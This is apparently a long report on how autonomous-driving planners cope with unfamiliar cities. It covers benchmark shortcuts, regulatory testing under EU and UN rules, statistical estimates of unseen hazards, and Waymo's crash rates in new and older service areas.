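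Large pretrained models seem to narrow the gap in perception. *WildDet3D* (2026) tested a detector that finds any object a user names in text or marks with a box. On Argoverse 2, a dataset it was not trained on for this test, it scored 40.3 out of 100, compared with 23.8 for the best earlier method. There is some evidence that pretrained models help with driving too. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026) found that driving policies built on features from the vision-language model BLIP-2 did better in unfamiliar conditions than a network trained without a pretrained model.

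Driving in another city also depends on rules and habits, which a model mostly cannot learn from photographs. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (November 2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, only on the Boston drives in nuScenes. The model's planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore.

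Cars in Singapore drive on the left, so the model had to deal with a new rule as well as new streets. The Boston figures may also overstate the model's performance, because many streets appear in both the training and evaluation data of nuScenes' original split. When Poh and colleagues retrained SparseDrive on a geographic split of both cities, its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

Letting the model adjust itself during the test, without human labels, recovered 10% to 36% of the accuracy lost in Singapore. *RoCA* (2025) instead changed how a planner was trained in Boston, and more than halved its collision rate in Singapore without adaptation there. *CityGen* (2026) generates training images in the style of the new city. It needs no labels from that city but does use a detailed map and sample images, so it still involves preparing for that specific place.

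Larger models' performance still depends on how similar a new place is to their training data. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* summarises results from Wayve, a British self-driving company. Wayve's large model could drive in cities similar enough to its training data, but needed new human driving data from places with clearly different traffic. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* concludes that current driving foundation models (large models intended for use in many places) degrade sharply when signs, rules or driving habits change.

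Researchers often cannot tell how new a city is to a pretrained model. They can remove Pittsburgh from a driving dataset, but the vision model they start with may already have been trained on pictures of its streets, among millions of others. Ordinary photographs would not teach the model the lane layout as directly as recorded drives do, but they could make the city easier to recognise. The uncertainty is greater when the model was pretrained on a company's own driving data, because the recordings may include the test streets themselves. Unless the developer publishes where the data came from, readers can be sure only that a "new" city was missing from the last stage of training.

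### Copying the car's current motion

A planner can also score well on recordings without using any information about the place. Suppose a recorded car is travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 2.5 m/s² for a red light. At that rate, it will stop after four seconds and 20 metres. A planner that receives the car's speed and acceleration can propose this path without detecting the light, because the human driver has already responded to the light by braking.

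Most driving consists of continuing what the car is already doing, so an average over ordinary scenes hides the cases where the planner needs to react. AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's recent motion and a navigation command but no camera images, exposed this weakness in nuScenes. *RoCA* reports that AD-MLP's planned paths were on average 0.66 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.95 metres for UniAD, which uses cameras. On a selected subset of scenes, AD-MLP was still closer to the human's path but collided in 1.40% of cases, compared with 0.47% for UniAD.

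NAVSIM leaves out many easy scenes and does not score the distance to the human driver's path. A planner that continues at constant speed scores only 20.7 out of 100. Löwens and colleagues showed that motion is still very informative when combined with knowledge of the place. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored camera features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. These features could contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the street usually was, but not the traffic at that moment.

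| What DrivoR receives, besides the car's motion and a navigation command | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9 |
| A detailed map | 86.6 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 |
| Current camera images | 93.7 |

The human drivers scored 94.8, so a planner with no information about the current traffic came within four points of them, partly by driving cautiously where traffic was usually dense. The planner could infer from memory that there was a crossing ahead, and from the car's motion that the driver had begun to brake.

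This method did much worse in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test where each route starts with the car standing still. The success rate was 30.5% with cameras and 9.5% with memories. The car's starting speed provided no information, and its later speed reflected only the planner's own decisions.

Copying also makes a small generalisation gap hard to interpret. Of the four planners Poh and colleagues tested, Ego-MLP had the smallest gap because it uses so little information about its surroundings, but it scored lowest in both familiar and new places.

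### Driving inside a reconstructed recording

A reconstructed-scene simulator turns a recording into a closed-loop test by fitting a three-dimensional model of the street to the recorded images. One common method, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the images. The simulator can then render the view from positions where the recording car never was, so the planner can leave the recorded path. The rendered images look more like a real street than CARLA's do, but they usually become less accurate further from the recorded path.

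In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one of these simulators, Nvidia's AlpaSim, to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep its lane and follow another car but cannot turn at junctions. They froze its vision network, added an input for the route and trained about 5% of the parameters. The system first learned from human drives, then practised in the reconstructed scenes with DAgger, where the expert was a program with access to the map.

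The researchers tested each version in 433 scenes that were not used in training. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, up to a maximum of 1. The original openpilot averaged 0.377. Training on human drives raised this to 0.766, and closed-loop practice in reconstructed scenes raised it to about 0.91. Over half of the improvement came from the training on human drives, in which the system learned to follow a route, an input the original openpilot could not receive.

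Gao, Liu and colleagues also used these 433 scenes to choose their method, so 0.91 may be too high an estimate for other scenes. The private leaderboard of Nvidia's 2026 challenge is a better check because it tests entries on scenes that the entrants have not received. The adapted system came third, which is good evidence that the team had not merely tuned it to the 433 scenes. However, new scenes can still come from familiar streets, as in NAVSIM.

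The system also improved in two simulators it had not trained in. On HUGSIM, its score rose from 0.182 to 0.460, about level with the two best competitors. On Odyssey, which tests longer routes, it rose from 11.2 to 49.4 out of 100. However, 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes share driving logs with one round of the system's training. Relative to other planners, the system scored only 1.4 points higher on those routes than on the rest, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The overlap may have made no difference or may account for a good part of the score, so HUGSIM gives clearer evidence that the training carried over.

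Results on recordings predicted these closed-loop scores poorly. DrivoR beat the adapted openpilot on NAVSIM, 93.7 to 88.5, but lost to it in AlpaSim, 0.349 to 0.907. The AlpaSim comparison is unfair to DrivoR, which had not trained on that simulator's images. But the adapted openpilot also led on HUGSIM, where neither had trained, by 0.460 to 0.322.

AlpaSim's traffic does not react to the planner's car, so a car that stops correctly at a junction but sets off slightly later than the human did can be hit from behind. The scoring also ignores traffic lights. Practice in reconstructed scenes greatly improved steering, especially in turns, but the number of front collisions the system caused stayed at about 15 in the 433 scenes.

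A programmed rule kept the number much lower by limiting speed according to openpilot's original estimate of the vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed that limit, the number rose to 76. RealEngine, another simulator of this kind, inserts extra road users to make the traffic harder. In its ordinary closed-loop test, Löwens and colleagues' planner scored 72.3 with memories and 88.2 with cameras. With the extra road users, the scores fell to 28.1 with memories and 53.8 with cameras.

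## Official tests for unanticipated conditions

An approval authority tests a vehicle to decide whether a company may sell it or carry passengers in it, so the company needs to know what it must achieve and how to contest a failure. Publishing the test gives every company the same conditions and lets anyone repeat them, but engineers can then prepare for exactly those conditions. Keeping the test secret, as PerceptOR's testers did, makes preparation harder, but it also makes the test harder to repeat or to challenge as unreasonable.

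One way to ease the conflict is to publish the pass mark but not the test values. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in the European Union, makes this possible for vehicles that cut in ahead of the car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

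v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, β is the car's maximum deceleration (6 m/s² for most cars), ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance, v²/(2β), divided by v. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

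At a closing speed of 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds, and at 45 km/h it is 1.29 seconds. A tester who chooses 45 km/h and 1.4 seconds on the morning of the test is therefore applying a standard the company has known for years. The company can't tune the car for that one case, so it has to prepare for the whole range. But it still knows that the test will include a cut-in, so keeping the values secret doesn't show how the car would respond to a kind of event its engineers never considered.

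### Known and unknown hazards

The standard ISO 21448, published by ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a working camera may mistake a white lorry for sky. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

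Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle, since one car may stop for a fallen ladder that another drives into. Engineers shrink area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They shrink area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) by discovering its scenarios, which then move to area 2 until engineers address them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones.

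A tester can know of a scenario that a company does not. Before Waymo's mapping crews found the mannequins in Los Angeles, a tester who had walked down the street could have included them in a secret test. Such tests can reveal hazards the company has missed, but they cannot include those the tester has not thought of either.

### Estimating how much is missing

Engineers can count the scenarios in areas 1 and 2, but not those they have yet to discover. They can, however, estimate how often a car will meet something new, with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a record contains n encounters, and N₁ of them are of types that occur only once in it, the probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type is about

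N₁ / n

The reason is that removing an encounter from the record also removes its type only if that type occurred once. If 30 of 1,000 encounters are of types seen only once, 30 of the 1,000 possible removals would leave a record without the removed encounter's type. The chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is therefore about 3%, though random variation alone could put the true figure between roughly 2% and 4%.

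If each encounter has a 3% chance of being an unseen type, a trip with 50 independent encounters has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of including at least one.

The estimate depends heavily on how engineers define a type. Suppose the 30 single encounters include a ladder, a mattress and 18 other objects lying in the road, and the record already has a type called "object in lane". Assigning all 20 to that type lowers the estimate from 3% to 1% without any further driving. If the engineers instead distinguish every object by colour, size and time of day, nearly every encounter becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%. A useful definition groups situations that the system handles in the same way. But the mailbox and the cones in the PlanT 2.0 tests show that a planner may group objects differently from the engineers.

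The estimate also applies only if the next road resembles those already driven. A record from dry Arizona streets might give an estimate of 0.5%, but that figure would be of little use on the first day of snow in Boston. Many encounters on one street, like repeated runs on one route, are also not fully independent, so they should be counted as fewer encounters.

The 3% covers areas 3 and 4 together, because most new things are harmless. If the car responded dangerously in 3 of the 30 single encounters, the same reasoning gives about 0.3% for encounters that are both new and hazardous. With only three cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The calculation is valid only if the car had not trained on those encounters when it met them.

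A condition that has occurred twice is no longer unseen, but two examples may be too few for a system to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a study of machine learning in sensor devices, therefore extends the Good–Turing idea from conditions with no examples to those with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. This extension would also suit driving records.

### Searching for failures automatically

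Instead of waiting for rare events on the road, engineers can search for them in a simulator. They describe a scenario with parameters, such as the speeds of two cars and the gap between them, and let a program choose the values. The simplest program draws them as often as they occur in real traffic. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the quantity to estimate as

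p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

where X is a set of traffic conditions, P₀ is how often each set occurs, f(X) measures how safely the simulated drive went, and γ is the limit below which it counts as dangerous. The study uses a graded measure because right and wrong are hard to define in advance. A car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it has broken a rule, but may have done the right thing.

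Ordinary sampling wastes most runs on safe traffic. Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves less than a second to react, and the car crashes in 20% of those and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce 100 crashes. If the program makes half of all cut-ins this tight, it needs only 1,000 runs. It has drawn tight cut-ins 5,000 times too often, so it gives each crash a weight of 1/5,000, and

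(100 × 1/5,000) / 1,000 = 0.00002,

which is again 2 in 100,000.

The saving is so large here because the engineer already knew which condition was dangerous. In a real search, the engineer has to find that condition among many parameters. In the 2018 study's motorway scenario, importance sampling was 2 to 20 times as fast as ordinary sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) combines the method with deep learning to handle more parameters.

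Adversarial search changes the other cars' movements step by step to make the tested car do worse, until it crashes or the program stops. This can find a failure quickly, but it does not estimate how often such failures occur. A crash that requires three drivers to swerve at the same instant may never happen on a real road, so engineers still need P₀ to judge how much the discovery matters.

All these methods search only the space that their designers described. In the 2018 study, X consists of traffic conditions and the behaviour of other vehicles. If no parameter represents floodwater, the program will never test a flooded road, however long it runs. The studies cited in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) include separate searches for lane changes, car-following, cut-ins and pedestrian crossings, and someone had to specify each situation first. Automated search is therefore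 good at finding dangerous combinations of familiar conditions. It can move these combinations from area 3 to area 2, but it cannot find hazards in area 3 that involve conditions its parameters don't represent.

### Which tests can reveal a problem nobody listed

Because every method has blind spots, the United Nations has developed a "multi-pillar" approach that combines several. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* lists six parts:

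| Part | Can it reveal a problem nobody listed? |
|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | No, although compiling it may prompt somebody to think of one |
| Simulation | Only new combinations of things that the simulator represents |
| Track test | Sometimes, because real sensors meet real reflections, glare and dirt |
| Real-road test | Yes, if the problem occurs during a short drive |
| Audit | Yes, if an auditor notices a gap in the company's reasoning |
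| In-service monitoring | Yes, but only after the public has met the problem |

The scenario catalogue is the easiest part to prepare for. According to DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, international work on scenarios includes about ten "essential" ones that every system must face in tests. These set a common minimum, and a car that fails one clearly isn't ready, but passing all of them provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

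Real roads contain hazards that testers didn't plan, but approval drives are short. If a hazard occurs on average once every 1,000 km, a 100 km drive has about a 10% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would encounter it about 200 times a day. Monitoring cars in service will therefore find many problems that no affordable approval test could, and recalls show that it does. But passengers and other road users are then the first people exposed to those problems.

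An auditor can identify hazards that a car may not be prepared for by reviewing the company's documents before any driving test. If the documents describe how the car detects standing water but not how it decides whether to enter it, the auditor can ask about the omission. This depends on the auditor's imagination and on how candid the company is in its documents.

### The law in late 2026

The UN has written the multi-pillar approach into two regulations with matching technical requirements. On 24 June 2026, twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom, voted to establish a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, now numbered 26. The vote appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that collects vehicle regulation documents. The other regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to an older agreement under which countries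 recognise one another's approvals.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN forum had approved the rules, but Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by late January 2027, it becomes binding on the countries that accept it. Even then, no car gets automatic permission to drive on public roads, because national authorities issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

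Both texts centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Companies therefore have less of a fixed test to prepare for, and most of the evidence comes from them.

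Assessors check that evidence with "confirmatory" tests. How freely they may choose them depends partly on official guidance, which the UN forum could adopt in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The proposals so far deal with the tester's dilemma in different ways:

- The European Commission proposed that assessors may choose scenarios in the light of the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in the safety case, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises.
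- SAE International proposed that an assessor who finds a scenario missing from the company's evidence should tell the company and request more evidence under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
- A second SAE proposal would have confirmatory tests check the accuracy of the company's own results, except for real-road tests that nobody can repeat precisely, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.
- An August proposal covers disputes. If a car appears to fail, the company repeats the test. If it gets the same result, it develops a remedy, and if not, the two sides discuss the difference, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

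SAE's first proposal is fair to companies, but engineers can work on a scenario as soon as they learn of it, so the test is no longer a surprise. The August proposal keeps the first run a surprise, which seems the better compromise. But a repeat run can have a different result by chance. A car that fails a scenario half the time has an even chance of passing a single repeat, and that pass would not show that the assessor was wrong. Both sides should therefore run the scenario many times and compare failure rates.

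EU Regulation 2022/1426 already applies and gives the authority considerable freedom over the tests. The company declares the system's limits, and the authority then chooses combinations of speed, road curvature, target and other parameters. The authority can add scenarios from within the operational design domain and must record its choices so that others can repeat the test. The test rules do not require it to keep those choices secret or to reveal them beforehand.

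The list of obstacles is open-ended too. The car must avoid objects "such as" a dustbin or a fallen bicycle, so a tester could use a vending machine instead. The car also must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a small branch. A car would therefore fail if it hit unfamiliar objects or if it made an emergency stop for all of them.

The company has more influence over location. It and the authority jointly choose the test site, which can be a track or public roads. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a parking facility, and the company must describe the areas of operation in its application. Approval for one city therefore does not establish that the car can drive in another.

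The tests also can't show that a system meets the regulation's suggested safety target of one death per ten million hours of driving. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a hundred cars would have to drive day and night for about 34 years without a death to show this with 95% confidence. The authority has to rely on the company's analysis for the overall risk and use its own tests as spot checks.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed tests for automated parking. Testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a bend or just after the foot of a ramp, and can demand further conditions and scenarios. But the company specifies the smallest road user that the car must detect, so the authority can choose an unexpected position for the object more easily than an unexpected size. The amendment prepares for parking systems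 to be approved in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles remained under a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. That cap also limits how many cars can encounter an unlisted hazard before engineers learn of it.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, argued that much of the testing should take place on the route where the vehicle will operate. It would not approve a route in Milton Keynes on the basis of tests in Greenwich and Coventry, because road layouts vary too much. But the developer would then know the test route in advance, so a pass would be weak evidence of how the car will cope when something on the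 route changes. The approach suits a shuttle on a fixed route better than a taxi service that covers a city.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, so NHTSA has no general pre-sale approval test to which it could add an undisclosed scenario. It acts mainly after sale, through investigations and recalls. China's representative told the June meeting that the country was willing to implement the global regulation. The national rules that follow will determine how far assessors in either country can use undisclosed scenarios.

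UN drafters also plan at least two rounds of amendments to their texts, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A worked specification for one test

None of these texts sets out a complete test on unknown routes, but their provisions can be combined into one. Suppose a company claims that its car can drive in any town in a region without first mapping the town or training on data from it. The authority wants to be 95% confident that the car fails on fewer than 5% of ordinary trips there.

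| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who picks the routes? | An independent tester draws pairs of addresses at random. The company and the authority agree only on the region, the permitted conditions and the pass mark. |
| What may the company prepare? | It may study the traffic code. It must freeze its software, settings and maps before the draw, and its data logs must show that it has never recorded in the region. |
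| When does it learn the routes? | The car receives each destination at the start of the trip, as it would from a passenger. The tester erases anything the car stored on earlier trips. |
| How many routes are there? | The car drives 124 routes once each, spread over different days, hours and weather. |
| What is a failure? | A collision, a serious traffic offence, a necessary takeover by the tester's safety driver, or a trip that the car cannot finish without remote help. |
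| What is the pass mark? | At most two failures. |
| What does the tester record? | The software version, route, weather, sensor data, requests for help, emergency manoeuvres, interventions and type of each encounter. |
| When do routes retire? | After one use. The tester publishes them once the authority has decided. |

The number of routes follows from the binomial formula. If p is the car's true failure rate, its chance of passing is

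Σₖ₌₀² C(124, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁴⁻ᵏ

A car at the limit, failing on 5% of trips, has just under a 5% chance of passing this test. A shorter test of 59 routes with no failures allowed would give the same protection but reject more good cars. A car that fails on only 1% of trips would pass the short test 55% of the time and the longer one 87% of the time. At five trips a day, one car would take 12 days to complete the short test and 25 to complete the longer one.

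The test measures whether the car can find its way and deal with ordinary traffic in an unfamiliar place. Most failures would probably be wrong turns, needless stops and calls for help. A 5% limit would be far too lax for injuries. Assessing the risk of serious injury requires the far larger body of evidence in the safety case.

Random trips will also contain few strange hazards. At 8 km each, 124 trips cover about 1,000 km, which gives a 63% chance of meeting a hazard that occurs once every 1,000 km and a 9% chance for one that occurs once every 10,000 km. The tester should add a closed-track session with 20 blocked-road situations, drawn from a sealed pool devised by people outside the company. Each situation needs a counterpart in which the road is clear enough to drive through, so that a car cannot pass the test by always stopping. As with 20 routes, avoiding all 20 hazards would only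 put the failure rate for that pool below 13.9%.

Testers can compute the Good–Turing estimate from the record of encounters if they fix the list of types before the first trip. If 12 of 2,000 encounters are of types seen only once, about 0.6% of future encounters in the region will be of types the test missed. If the figure is 6%, the authority has reason to require more driving before it draws any conclusion.

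The company may contest a failure by examining the record and asking for repeat runs. Even if the car passes the repeats, the failure should stand unless the tester's equipment or safety driver caused it. If passing a repeat erased the failure, a car that fails 8% of first attempts and passes half of its repeats would appear to fail only 4% of the time.

A company that fails may train on the published routes and apply again, and the tester then draws new routes. Repeated applications need the same correction as multiple versions of one system. If the authority allows two attempts, it should design each test so that a car at the 5% limit has no more than a 2.5% chance of passing.

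## Evidence from driverless services entering new cities

A company that carries paying passengers has little reason to enter a city unprepared. Waymo, the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, prepares for each city in stages over many months, so its record in new cities shows how its cars perform after considerable local preparation.

### How a service enters a city

Waymo's arrival in Denver shows the usual steps:

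1. Employees drive the cars. They began in September 2025, mapping the streets and testing the cars in winter weather. According to Westword's *No-mo drivers*, they were still in the driver's seat ten months later.
2. The cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel. Waymo announced this stage in July 2026 and limited it at first to a few neighbourhoods.
3. Invited members of the public ride. On 1 September Waymo began choosing riders from a sign-up list, for trips within 60 square miles, as CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports.
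4. Anyone can ride, and the area grows. Waymo (2026) opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone on 14 October, and two weeks later announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five metropolitan areas.

In each new city, Waymo compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary (Waymo, 2025). LAGR also used a baseline, but Waymo does its own testing. Results for each city from before the adjustments would measure the generalisation gap directly.

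Waymo took about a year to open in Denver, where it had planned to start service in early 2026. Snow explains only part of the wait, since San Diego, where winters are mild, took ten months. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, dates the first drives in San Diego to 3 November 2025. Public rides began in both cities on the same day. Both also received Waymo's new sixth-generation hardware, so some of the delay may have come from preparing a new vehicle rather than a new place.

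By November 2026, Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That total was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*), and at that pace it would have passed 350 million by early December.

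Most of this driving takes place in cities where the services have operated longer. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

### New trips on known streets

By a rough calculation, a robotaxi service in a new city will have driven almost every street within a few weeks, while almost every trip will still be a new combination of start and destination. Suppose the service area is 60 square miles, with 1,200 miles of street and 5,000 places where a car can stop. That makes about 25 million combinations, and a fleet that drives 1,000 trips a day would need 68 years to try each one once. But if the fleet has 50 cars that each drive 140 miles a day, it drives 7,000 miles daily, nearly six times the length of the street network.

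The first drive down each street would be the best evidence of how the car handles an unseen place. Waymo makes those drives in the first stage of its process, with an employee ready to take over. Its published crash rates exclude these first drives because they cover only miles driven without a human driver.

After the first few weeks, what remains new is mostly change on known streets, such as roadworks, floods, crowds and power cuts.

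### The dispute over prior maps

Waymo argues for prior maps because they help nearly every part of the system. Entering a city gradually also lets a company find local hazards while a person can still take over.

Wayve and Tesla favour systems that need little local preparation. A company that doesn't have to survey a city can enter it sooner. Another argument is that a system that always has an accurate map may come to depend on it, much as PlanT 2.0 depended on cones, and then drive badly when the road has changed. A system without a map gets far more practice at working out the road from its sensors, because it has to do so everywhere.

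The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Waymo (2022) said it aimed to build software that generalises from place to place, and that it tested in 13 states instead of validating its cars for specific routes. By 2025 it reported that it needed fewer local adjustments with each new city.

Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the number of autonomous Tesla vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. However, registered cars are not necessarily in daily driverless service, and a larger fleet does not mean that Tesla has entered more cities. Tesla served riders only in Texas and Florida, and it opened in San Antonio months after Waymo. Waymo, which maps its cities, has so far spread to more of them than Tesla, though it also started years earlier.

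Tesla's safety record is harder to judge. The company claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since they launched in Austin in mid-2025. Waymo counts every crash with an injury, whoever was at fault, so the two records do not measure the same thing. Judging Tesla's claim also requires knowing how many miles its taxis have driven. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 0.8 million miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's cars do better than that. Showing that they at least match Waymo's rate of 0.67 would take about 4.5 million such miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, points out that Waymo, unlike other companies, volunteers its driverless mileage.

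Wayve's tour of 90 cities in 90 days is closer in design to a test on unseen places, because 90 cities are a much better sample of places than a million miles in one city. If a car completed one drive in each of 90 randomly chosen cities with no intervention, we could be 95% confident that such a drive would fail in at most 3.3% of cities. But the number of cities is hard to interpret without the number of interventions, because an attentive safety driver can get almost any car through a city. Wayve's large model also needed new human driving data from places with clearly different traffic, as an earlier section described.

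Waymo's low crash rates come from cars that all had a map, months of local preparation, several kinds of sensor and remote staff. The rates show that this combination works, but not how much the map contributes. A direct test would run two copies of the same frozen system on the same streets of a new city, one with the map and one without, each with a safety driver, and count the interventions.

### Crash rates against human drivers

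The main independent study is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, published by the IIHS in July 2026. They took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents. Because companies must report minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, they then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. Only 22% met that standard, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver.

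Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so the 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing only for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

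The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable, but small errors in that judgement would not change it. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. For Waymo to match that rate, the researchers would have had to exclude about 140 of its reportable crashes by mistake, nearly a quarter of all the crashes they excluded across all companies. Human drivers also leave about half of all crashes unreported, so their true crash rate is higher than the reported one.

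*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's own researchers of the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below. The second covered 56.7 million miles and compared eleven types of crash separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

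Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on what companies tell the regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the driving population overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the comparison in collaboration with Waymo.

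In all of these studies, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The studies provide much less evidence about cities Waymo has just entered, because so few of the miles were driven there. Atlanta, the newest area in Waymo's published comparison, accounts for 3% of the miles. If the injury rate there doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million miles.

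### Do newer cities match older ones?

Waymo publishes separate figures for five areas. The table gives crashes in which anyone was hurt, per million miles on surface streets.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
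| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The last column is a poor measure of how well the cars adapt to a new place, because the human rate varies more than threefold between cities. Waymo's own rate is more useful. Austin and Atlanta together had about 18 injury crashes in 29.7 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.68 in the three older areas. The 95% interval for the ratio of the newer cities' rate to the older areas' rate runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1.5. The data show no sign that the newer cities are worse, but they don't rule out a rate over 40% higher.

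A small sample has already produced a misleading crash rate for one new city, Austin. The IIHS study found Waymo's crash rate there to be 4% higher than the human rate, while it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the Austin sample was relatively small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024. A million miles at the human rate would produce about four reportable crashes, and a count of four is compatible with a true average anywhere from one to ten. Waymo's later Austin figures count only injury crashes, but they make it unlikely that its cars there ever crashed as often as the IIHS figure implied.

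Waymo has not published crash rates for the other ten areas, and rates for the newest ones would mean little. Its roughly 4,000 cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, or 12,500 miles each, so a fleet of 50 would drive about 625,000 miles in its first three months. At the average human rate, those cars would have 2.4 injury crashes on average, and there would still be a 9% chance of having none. A first quarter without an injury crash would therefore not quite show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

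Showing that driving in a new city is as safe as in the old ones takes far longer. Suppose an analyst wants to detect whether a new city has double Waymo's usual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Over 15 million miles, the usual rate would produce about 10 crashes and the doubled rate about 20. If the analyst raises an alarm at 16 or more crashes, the chance of an alarm is 5% at the usual rate and 84% at the doubled rate. Fifty cars would need six years to drive that far. Fleets grow, so the actual wait will be shorter, but the service will no longer be new to the city by then.

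### School buses

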